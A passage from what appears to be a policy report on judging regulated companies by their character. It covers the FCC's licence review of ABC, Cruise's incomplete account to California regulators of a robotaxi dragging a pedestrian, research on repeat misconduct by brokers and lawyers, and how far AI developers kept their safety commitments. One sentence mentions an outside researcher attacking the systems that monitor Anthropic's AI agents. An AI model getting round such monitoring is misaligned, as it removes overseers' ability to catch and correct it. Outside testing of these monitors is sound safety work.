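A rule that only adjudicated facts count would have helped ABC, since no court or agency had found that Disney discriminated. The FCC could still have investigated, but it could not have treated the allegation as evidence of bad character until a court or agency had found it true. However, courts are slow, and a company can settle to avoid a finding, as General Tire did with the SEC. The rule also doesn't ensure that a finding is relevant, which was the problem with the Fox petition.

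The FCC gave few reasons for its April order. It did not explain which of Disney's answers were inadequate or why a licence review was essential. Its lawyers addressed the first point only after Disney had sued, and only in general terms. Reasons written at the time would have given ABC something specific to answer, and a judge could have compared them with how the agency treated other companies. They would not have prevented retaliation, since an official can invent reasons. A division chief signed the order under delegated authority, without a vote by the commissioners, just as staff had dismissed the Fox petition. In the RKO case, by contrast, the commissioners voted, and three of the seven publicly opposed the refusals.

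Judicial review helped ABC most, but it took seven months and required a company with Disney's resources. Some of the damage had already happened by then. ABC said in August that no candidate for office had appeared on *The View* since the FCC's inquiry in February, and that it had passed over guests and video clips it would otherwise have used. Commissioner Anna Gomez (2026), who opposed the order, said on the day it appeared that revoking a licence could take years and that the company could challenge a revocation in court. Two weeks later, she wrote of the revived WPVI complaint, in a letter to Disney's chief executive, that "the process is the punishment". The slow process and the right to go to court are some comfort to a licensee, but the threat of revocation puts pressure on it for as long as the review is open.

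The Media and Democracy Project could not easily get a court to consider the Fox dismissal because the full commission had never ruled on its appeal. The FCC's delay left ABC under threat and let Fox keep its licence. It also meant that the courts of appeals, where the FCC said challenges belonged, had no final decision to review in either case. A right of appeal is therefore much less useful without a deadline for the regulator's decision.

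A frontier AI developer would have similar reasons to worry about an official with broad power to judge its character. Its models answer political questions for very large audiences, and its executives argue in public about how governments should regulate them. The First Amendment would give an American developer some protection against punishment for those opinions, as it did ABC. It would help less if the company had angered the government in some other way, for example by refusing to sell to it on the government's terms. The company would then depend more on ordinary licensing rules, including which facts the regulator may consider and how soon a court can review the regulator's reasons.

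## Cruise: a driverless-car permit suspended after an incomplete account of a crash

On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company in San Francisco, and gave more specific reasons than the FCC had for its order to ABC's stations. One of Cruise's cars had dragged an injured woman along the street, and Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging. The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a second state regulator. Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), had hired the firm. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but they did not interview any regulators.

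### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing the road near Market Street against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at nearly 22 miles an hour and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car started to react only a quarter of a second before it hit her, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour, then ran over her and stopped.

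The car then moved again, which Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, traced to an error about where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of a mistake in its map. The car drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, not because it had detected her.

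Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) is more critical. It argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact, and that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making its cars wait for a remote employee's approval before moving again after hitting a pedestrian. On either view, Cruise was most clearly responsible for the dragging, which it did not mention to regulators.

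### What Cruise knew by morning

Some of Cruise's contractors probably knew about the dragging within minutes. One went to the scene, saw blood two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and photographed the trail. A remote operator in Arizona could "see and hear the bumps", according to a Cruise interviewer's notes, but Cruise did not interview the operators until more than a week after the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the crisis team had to discover the dragging for itself, although the remote staff seemed to have known about it almost at once.

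Cruise's executives spent the night dealing with the press coverage. Early reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Staff showed reporters a slowed-down version of a 14-second video that proved those reports wrong but ended before the dragging. Shortly after midnight they also drafted a line for journalists that they did not yet know was false: the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

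At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, reported in the company's emergency chat channel that the car seemed to have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. This was discussed at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. The full 45-second video, from nine cameras, reached the channel at 6:28. At a 6:45 meeting, senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement and decided against it. Staff kept telling reporters about the "complete stop" into the afternoon, although by then senior members of the communications team knew it was untrue.

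### What each regulator saw and heard

For each official meeting on October 3, Cruise planned that Wood would play the full video over the internet and his colleagues would wait for questions. Staff called this letting the video "speak for itself", and they did not plan to raise the dragging themselves.

- The mayor's office met Cruise that morning. Its transport adviser watched the video over a poor connection and asked nothing about the dragging.
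- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, met Cruise at 10:30. A Cruise lawyer had told colleagues beforehand that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The video kept freezing, and at one point Wood paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the rules required "post-crash details".
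- The DMV's meeting began at 11:30. Its director attended in person at Cruise's offices, where he had already arranged to discuss expanding the company's fleet. According to Cruise's staff, the connection failed again. Nobody mentioned the dragging.
- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose permit Cruise also needed to carry passengers in driverless cars, got a telephone call at about 12:30. Cruise's employee left out the dragging. He says that he offered to show the video, and internal messages from that month support him, but the CPUC's analyst swore that he did not.
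- The city's transport agency, police and fire department met Cruise at 3:30. This time the video played properly. The officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes.

Two of the four Cruise employees at the last meeting had never seen the full video. One compared the moment when the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning". The movement was so obvious that when officials from NHTSA and the DMV asked nothing about it, Cruise should have suspected that they had not seen it. One of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague after the NHTSA meeting that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

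The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and asked Cruise for the full video on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a different compilation, without the camera angles that best showed the dragging. After officials objected, Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. Meanwhile, a paralegal had reported "no updates" to NHTSA in a follow-up report that no lawyer had checked. NHTSA required three crash reports, and Cruise described the dragging only in the last, filed on November 3, after GM pressed it to do so.

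### The two grounds for suspension

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites a separate rule for each complaint. The safety rule applies when the department concludes from the performance of a manufacturer's vehicles that they are not safe for public operation. The DMV reasoned that a car that tried to pull over with a person underneath "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" to such accidents.

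The misrepresentation ground applies when a manufacturer has "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. According to the order, the video Cruise showed on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV said the omission made it harder to judge promptly whether the cars were safe.

The car's behaviour and Cruise's incomplete account of the crash needed different remedies. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and wrote a software update that, it said, would have kept the car still. But the update was no evidence that Cruise would fully report its next crash. Before it would consider lifting the suspension, the DMV also wanted Cruise to explain in detail why it had not shared complete data at the start.

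The California DMV counted Cruise's silence as misrepresentation. Its order does not allege that Cruise meant to deceive anyone, whereas the FCC would now have to show such intent in a similar case. For Cruise's separate permit to test cars without drivers, the DMV used a rule about any "act or omission" that makes testing unreasonably risky, which is a more accurate description of what happened than misrepresentation.

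Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told the director so on the morning of the suspension. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered the full video being shown, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of Wood's computer did not settle the matter. When officials rejected the compilation on October 13, one reportedly asked, "where is the 9 camera view?", which suggests that they had seen at least part of the full version. Quinn Emanuel thought it likely that Wood had played it and that the connection had kept officials from seeing the dragging, but called the dispute "beside the point" because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV what happened.

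Cruise also claimed in a blog post that day that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this claim misleading. The commission had received the video only on October 19, two weeks after asking for it. Cruise's written answers, sent the same day, mentioned the attempt to pull over but still did not say that the car had dragged anyone.

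The DMV suspended the permit 22 days after the crash, before any hearing. Cruise could ask for one, but its cars had to stay off the road in the meantime, whereas RKO kept its television stations running through years of litigation. The difference is reasonable, because a badly designed car can injure someone the next day. But suspending a permit before a hearing means that a company can lose its business over a disputed memory of a video call. In this case, the safety ground gave some protection against a mistaken suspension, because nobody disputed that the car had dragged the woman.

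### The law firm's findings

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. No one was in charge of making sure that officials got the facts. The chief legal officer said he had attended the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. Senior leaders disbanded the emergency team that evening. When NHTSA warned Cruise that it would open an investigation, staff drafted talking points that questioned the agency's motives and called such investigations "punitive". Two employees had heard secondhand that a colleague felt relieved after the DMV meeting because the officials had not noticed the dragging.

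The firm nevertheless concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would give NHTSA the full video and try to hide it from the DMV on the same day.

Luu, who published condensed notes on the report, thought the conduct it condemned was normal for a technology company, and probably more open than that of most large ones. If that is right, Cruise's staff may have been following habits they learned in their industry, and a regulator that licenses other software companies should expect the same habits.

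### Settlements and new rules

Cruise settled with three authorities in 2024, for a little over $2.1 million in total. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) did not have to prove intent, since its rules forbid misleading it even by omission. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the facts. Cruise agreed to pay that sum, the maximum, and to provide reports on collisions in California, according to Claims Journal (2024). The CPUC approved the settlement on June 20. It declined the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report, according to SFist (2024). SFist also put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million.

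In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. Products Liability Law Reporter describes a two-year order, which NHTSA could extend by a year, with quarterly meetings and a plan for better reporting. Cruise maintained that it had acted in good faith.

In November, Cruise also accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The company agreed to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. They gave the company credit for publishing its internal investigation and for the departure of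 the employees responsible.

Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan had resigned in November 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Eleven people involved in the briefings had left by January, and Cruise had cut about a quarter of its workforce. GM replaced nearly all the managers, according to Fortune (2024). But Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service in San Francisco, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Cruise's new managers never had to report a serious crash of a driverless taxi in California, whereas the NRC could watch how Three Mile Island's new managers behaved once the reactor was running again.

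The misrepresentation ground quoted above comes from permit rules that California has since rewritten. Inside Global Tech reports that the DMV finalised the new rules on April 28, 2026, and that they leave the CPUC's separate requirements unchanged. Companies must now report more about system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and collisions, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed or operating area when public safety requires it.

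These limits give the DMV milder options when a car has a defect, but they do little about a company that leaves facts out. The additional reports should make the DMV less dependent on what a company chooses to say in a meeting, but they will help only if they are complete. Cruise left the dragging out of a federal report that was required to include it.

### Deceit or incompetence

Cruise probably did not plan to hide the dragging from regulators. Its staff had prepared answers in case NHTSA asked about it, and sent NHTSA the video before filing the incomplete report. Cruise supplied the evidence itself, whereas RKO had tried to take credit for documents that a rival gave the FCC.

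But incompetence does not fully explain the omission either. The paralegal who drafted the first NHTSA report said he did not know about the dragging. The two lawyers he asked to approve it did know, and one of them had that morning called it the biggest issue. Cruise also had a motive to keep quiet, since it wanted the DMV's permission to expand. It later admitted intent, which is significant, although companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial. Quinn Emanuel's more favourable conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because Cruise and GM were its clients and it heard only their side. Most likely, some employees expected to discuss the dragging and were content to leave it out when nobody asked.

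In the South Texas board's terms, that is closer to a defect of character than of competence. Cruise's engineers had worked out the essential facts within about six hours, and the company had lawyers and a government affairs department to pass them on, but it was not willing enough to volunteer bad news to its regulators.

Whether Cruise meant to deceive should not have affected the decision to suspend its permits. The DMV lacked the same facts either way. If it had needed to prove intent, the cars could have stayed on the road for months during the investigation. Requiring proof of intent would also favour companies whose executives avoid learning about problems.

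Intent matters more when a regulator decides whether to give a permit back. If disorganisation caused the incomplete account, the company can require a senior engineer and a lawyer to approve every accident report, as Quinn Emanuel recommended, and the regulator can check that this happens. If managers lied, the regulator also has to re-examine their earlier statements, and it has little reason to trust new procedures while the same people run them.

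## Brokers and lawyers: whether past conduct predicts future conduct

The NRC, the FCC and the California DMV all treated a company's past conduct as a guide to its future conduct, and each relied on its own judgment of the case. Researchers have tested how well past conduct predicts future conduct among financial advisers and lawyers. Both professions screen newcomers for character and keep disciplinary records on thousands of people.

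### Financial advisers who offend again

American financial advisers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that Congress authorised to protect investors. FINRA publishes their job histories and disciplinary records in a database called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used these records to follow everyone registered between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. It counted six of FINRA's 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including customer complaints that ended in a payment, penalties from regulators and criminal cases, but not complaints that customers lost or withdrew.

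About 7.3 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and in an average year 0.6 per cent received a new misconduct disclosure. Of the current advisers with a record, 27 per cent had offended at least twice. If misconduct were random, only about 2 per cent would have done so. Egan and colleagues contrasted advisers with American doctors, more than half of whom face a malpractice claim at some point. Because so many doctors face a claim, having one does little to distinguish them from each other.

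An adviser's employer might explain the pattern, since a firm that pushes bad products will attract complaints against many of its staff. Egan and colleagues therefore compared advisers who worked for the same firm in the same county in the same year. Those with a record were still 2.4 percentage points more likely to receive a new disclosure that year. The average rate was 0.6 per cent, so advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to receive one.

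The extra risk faded slowly. Advisers had an 11 per cent chance of another disclosure in the first year after a disclosure, about 4 per cent in the fifth year and 1.5 per cent in the ninth. A single dispute that produced several entries could explain some of the early risk, but is unlikely to explain why the risk was still raised nine years later.

These records include only detected misconduct. If firms and customers watch known offenders more closely, the figures overstate the link between past and future offences. But about a quarter of advisers left the industry in the year after their misconduct and so could not offend again, which makes the link look weaker than it is.

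Qureshi and Sokobin, who both worked for FINRA, tested whether BrokerCheck could identify harmful brokers in advance in *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015). They studied 181,133 brokers who first registered in 2000 or later and probably dealt with the public. They counted a broker as having harmed an investor if a complaint led to an award or to a settlement above a threshold, which was $10,000 for most of the period. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of the brokers met that definition in fourteen years.

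Their model used each broker's complaints, discipline, finances and job history to estimate the risk of harm in the following year. The fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk contained more than 55 per cent of the harmful events, and the fifth with the lowest contained under 4 per cent. The model did almost as well on brokers the researchers had left out when building it.

Qureshi and Sokobin also added information that FINRA did not publish. The complaint records of a broker's coworkers improved the predictions, but examination scores and a group of undisclosed disciplinary matters did not. Those matters were mostly investigations and charges that had ended without action against the broker, so the result gives some support to the FCC's 1986 policy of ignoring most misconduct outside broadcasting until a court or agency has ruled on it.

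SLCG Economic Consulting, a litigation consultancy, objected that the study excluded 85 per cent of brokers, including those most likely to have misbehaved. This may partly explain why Qureshi and Sokobin found harm to be much rarer than the misconduct Egan and colleagues found, although the two teams also used different definitions. The exclusions are less clearly a problem for the study's ranking of the remaining brokers.

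### Base rates and false alarms

Both studies found that records predict misconduct, but neither result would justify barring everyone with a bad record. This is because most people with even a strong warning sign will not offend when the base rate, the share of the whole group that offends in a given period, is low.

Egan and colleagues' figures imply that among 10,000 advisers, about 728 have a record of misconduct and about 60 will commit new misconduct in a year. If advisers with a record are five times as likely as average to offend, their risk is 3 per cent, so about 22 of the 728 will offend.

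| | Offend this year | Do not offend this year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers with a record | 22 | 706 | 728 |
| Advisers without a record | 38 | 9,234 | 9,272 |
| All advisers | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

If a regulator barred all 728 advisers with a record, 706 of them, or 97 per cent, would have done nothing wrong that year. It would also miss 38 of the 60 offenders, because they had clean records. Even if a record multiplied the risk by ten, about 94 per cent of those barred would not have offended that year. Some of them would offend later, so the rule looks better over a whole career, but most advisers with a record have offended only once.

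Qureshi and Sokobin's model also raised many false alarms. When they flagged every case with above-average risk, they caught 1,889 of 2,656 harmful events but raised 334,126 false alarms, more than 176 for each correct warning. Investors can tolerate this because they can easily choose another broker, but a regulator that revoked licences on the same evidence would end the careers of many honest brokers.

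### Lawyers and the bar's character test

Bar examiners can keep people out of the legal profession but seldom do. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) reports that Connecticut's examiners refused only one or two applicants a year. Yet they asked every applicant about criminal convictions, debts, driving offences, mental health and much else.

Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, tested whether lawyers' answers on their bar applications predicted later discipline. They compared the application files of all 152 lawyers whom Connecticut had admitted between 1989 and 1992 and had disciplined by 2009 with those of a random sample of lawyers admitted in the same years who had not been disciplined. The study covered 1,343 people in all.

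Of the lawyers who later faced discipline, 23.8 per cent had reported overdue credit accounts when they applied, compared with 7.2 per cent of the others, and 5.6 per cent had reported a criminal conviction, compared with 2.1 per cent. The differences shrank once the researchers allowed for other factors. Overdue accounts then raised the probability of discipline by about 2.7 percentage points. A conviction raised it by about 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

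About 2.4 per cent of the lawyers admitted in those years ever faced discipline, and this low base rate was again the main obstacle to prediction. LSAC's *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, a summary of the same research, notes that a factor that doubled the risk would still leave it at only 5 per cent. Regulators are unlikely to refuse an applicant who has a 95 per cent chance of never facing discipline.

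The researchers also combined all the data into a single model. It correctly identified 2 of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find, and wrongly flagged no one. This result slightly understates how well the data predict discipline, because the model flagged a lawyer only if it put the chance of discipline above 50 per cent, a level hardly anyone could reach when discipline is so rare. A lower threshold would probably have identified more of the 145, but also flagged many lawyers who were never disciplined.

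Some of the factors may have had little to do with character. Levin suggests that applicants with debts are more likely to come from poorer families, attend lower-ranked law schools and end up working alone or in small firms. Lawyers in small practices often face discipline for neglecting cases or not returning calls, lapses that may result from a lack of office staff.

The study could use only what applicants had disclosed. None of the files mentioned discipline for cheating at university, which is surprising given how many students cheat. The study also could not show how applicants the examiners refused, or people they deterred from applying, would have behaved as lawyers.

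Florida admits some applicants on conditions, mainly because of addiction or mental illness. It later disciplined 10 of the 44 lawyers it admitted this way in 1998 and 1999, a far higher rate than Connecticut's. The difference is weaker evidence for screening than it first appears, because Florida was monitoring these lawyers and some of the discipline was for breaking the conditions themselves, for example by missing a drug test. A regulator that monitors people more closely will find more to punish, so the higher rate does not prove that it was right to monitor them.

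### Which records are worth having

An adviser's record predicted misconduct much better than a law graduate's, probably because it covered the same work the adviser would go on to do. An adviser who has misled one customer still meets customers and can still earn the same commissions. The bar's questions were mostly about conduct outside legal work, and on average more than ten years passed between a lawyer's admission and the complaint that led to discipline. This difference supports the nexus requirement that the NRC applied at South Texas.

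The research on other professions that Levin reviews fits this explanation. A study of 235 doctors disciplined by state medical boards found that discipline was strongly associated with unprofessional behaviour that supervisors had noted in medical school. Police recruits who left things out or were inconsistent when reporting their own past were more likely to face discipline later. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing candor, and it suggests that regulators are right to care about it. But a recruit's personal motive for hiding past drug use differs from a company's motive for hiding a defect.

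### Companies that offend repeatedly

Evidence about whole companies is thinner. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tracked corporate offending for at least five years, mostly among large American companies. Many companies offended occasionally, while others offended often or not at all. Some groups kept the same pattern over time and others changed.

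The oldest of these studies, by the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, followed 70 of the largest American corporations for an average of 45 years. Most had at least one violation, and some had enough for Sutherland to treat them as chronic offenders. For a large, old company, then, a single violation is about as uninformative as a single malpractice claim against a doctor. The number and seriousness of violations should be more useful, provided the regulator allows for size, since a company with many factories has more chances to break the rules.

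Even a long list of violations can mislead. Kluin and colleagues note that inspectors who find a serious problem return to see whether the company has fixed it, and may find more. The later violations partly reflect the inspectors' attention. Most of the studies also looked at only one or two kinds of offence, so they show little about whether a company that breaks one law is likely to break another. The FCC had to guess at this when it considered General Tire's foreign bribes.

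The studies mostly counted enforcement cases, not accidents. A company that often breaks safety rules may well have more accidents too, since the rules are meant to prevent them, but enforcement counts cannot confirm this. Some violations are trivial, and disasters are so rare that predicting them would produce even more false alarms than predicting harm by brokers.

There is also little agreement on whether punishment changes a company's behaviour. American prosecutors often settle with companies without convicting them, as they did with Cruise. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that these deals do not prevent reoffending, and points to multinationals that have avoided prosecution more than once. Such cases prove that a deal does not guarantee reform, but measuring how often deals fail would also require counting the companies that made one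 and then obeyed the law. *Crime and Punishment*, a study comparing these deals with guilty pleas, notes that there is little evidence about their effect on later conduct.

### From individuals to firms

A person remains the same person after changing jobs, but a company can change its managers, owners and finances while keeping its name and licence. Its old record may therefore describe an organisation that largely no longer exists.

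Egan and colleagues found that misconduct persisted to some extent at advisory firms. When the share of a firm's advisers with new misconduct was one percentage point higher in one year, it was about a third of a point higher in the next. Misconduct was also roughly 40 per cent more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of misconduct. These correlations do not show that the executives caused the misconduct.

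Hiring may help to explain why misconduct persists at some firms. Nearly half of advisers left their firm in the year after misconduct, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. Of those who left after misconduct, 44 per cent found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records, and firms that hired more of these advisers were less likely to dismiss staff for new misconduct. A firm that replaces its staff may therefore choose similar people. The NRC did not fully address this possibility when it expressed confidence in the new managers at Three Mile Island.

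Levin also describes research showing that lawyers' colleagues, clients and workplaces strongly affect how they behave. This makes an individual's record less useful for predicting conduct, because the person's next workplace may be different. But it can make a company's record more useful, because the company is the workplace, and its pay and deadlines may stay the same when its managers leave.

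### What this means for a handful of AI developers

There are too few frontier AI developers for this kind of statistics. Qureshi and Sokobin had more than 2,600 harmful events to estimate risks from, and enough brokers to test the model on cases that had not been used to build it. With half a dozen companies, one unusual developer could determine the result. Nobody can calculate how much a broken safety commitment raises the risk of a later accident, so a regulator that scored developers' character numerically would have to invent the weights.

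The studies of advisers and lawyers suggest that a developer's recent conduct in building and testing AI models should count for more than old misconduct or trouble in another business, and that repeated failures should count for more than a single one. These inferences come from other professions and could be wrong for companies that grow and reorganise as quickly as AI developers do.

If a regulator wrongly refused a licence to one of six developers, it would remove a sixth of the industry. But it could examine each of the six far more thoroughly than FINRA could examine 181,133 brokers, and would not have to rely on a few entries in a database.

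The value of a record also depends on what the regulator wants to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that one safety report in ten leaves out something important, and that a developer's history makes an omission five times as likely. A regulator that checked all of that developer's reports would then find a problem in half of them. Incomplete reports are probably much more common than disasters, so a poor record is a better reason to check a developer's next report than to predict an accident.

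If an accident could be catastrophic, a regulator may reasonably act on a small probability and accept many false alarms. But in the example of the 10,000 advisers, most of the new offenders had clean records. If the same is true of AI developers, precautions against a catastrophe should apply to all of them, including those that have always kept their promises.

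## The safety commitments AI developers made, and which they kept

Much of the public evidence about AI developers' recent conduct concerns their safety commitments, which are promises about testing, safeguards, resources and disclosure. Five companies have made enough of them to compare: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta (which owns Facebook) and xAI (which Elon Musk founded). They kept some promises on time and others late, openly revised or broke several more, and made some that were too vague to check.

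### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies signed later, but xAI never did. The signatories promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on the models' abilities and limits, and protect the models' weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.

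*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the commitments. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the item described. OpenAI earned 25 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The average was 16.

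The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen, including Meta, scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

A missing point does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights. The small gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mean little, since the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Some items were so broad that almost any activity would satisfy them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption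 on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Most of the missing points should therefore be grouped with the promises that nobody outside the company can check. A regulator with the power to demand documents could resolve many of them. The NRC might have counted the lack of evidence against the applicant, but doing so retrospectively would be unfair to companies that had never agreed to prove anything.

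Public reporting is easier to check, and Google was late with at least one report. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro for public use in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until April. Google said the March version was experimental, but that does not fully excuse the delay, because the public was already using the model.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

All five companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a model's risk intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would "not develop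 or deploy a model or system at all". Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agreement had no legal force and did not define the thresholds.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by August 2024, well before the deadline. Meta published one about a week before the summit. xAI had only a draft by then, in which it promised a revised version within three months. It did not publish one until August 2025, so it missed both the Seoul deadline and its own.

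Some companies published a document on time but left out part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen signatories just after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and the group found the risk thresholds vague across the industry.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, found that by December 2025 the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all contained conditions for halting both the development and the release of a model. xAI's framework had conditions only for halting release, although the company had signed a promise to stop both.

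It is harder to establish whether the companies follow their frameworks, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed the framework as still in progress. xAI had not answered the institute's 2026 survey, which may explain the new listing better than any change to its safeguards.

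### The promise to stop

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model is potentially the most expensive one a developer can make. Anthropic made it first, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models by level of danger and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

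On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to reinforce the parts of the policy that had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

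Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added provisions for risk reports with outside review, and METR has since reviewed part of one. Anthropic also let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. But outside review cannot replace a promise to stop, because a reviewer who finds a danger may be unable to make the company act on it.

TheZvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. It is fairer to say that Anthropic openly revised them, since it published the change and its reasons for it. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

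In November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A large enough speed-up, whether observed or expected, meets the threshold, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic could have put off the consequences by waiting for firmer evidence, so the statement counts in its favour. It counts for less than it would have a year earlier, when Anthropic was still promising to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Securities law also gave the company a strong reason to tell investors.

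Three other developers weakened similar promises. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its earlier commitment to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has said it would announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

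In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support a slowdown or pause, but only if the other leading developers stopped too. The argument for such conditions is that a developer that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and does little to reduce the overall danger. This may well be right, but the same argument applied when the companies first promised to stop, because they already had rivals and no promise that those rivals would stop too.

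The thresholds are another weakness. The institute's reviewers found that few in any company's framework were quantitative, so outsiders often cannot tell when a model has crossed one. Even a company that had not withdrawn its promise to stop could have avoided stopping by deciding that its latest model was just below the threshold.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the capacity of the chips that train and run AI models). OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

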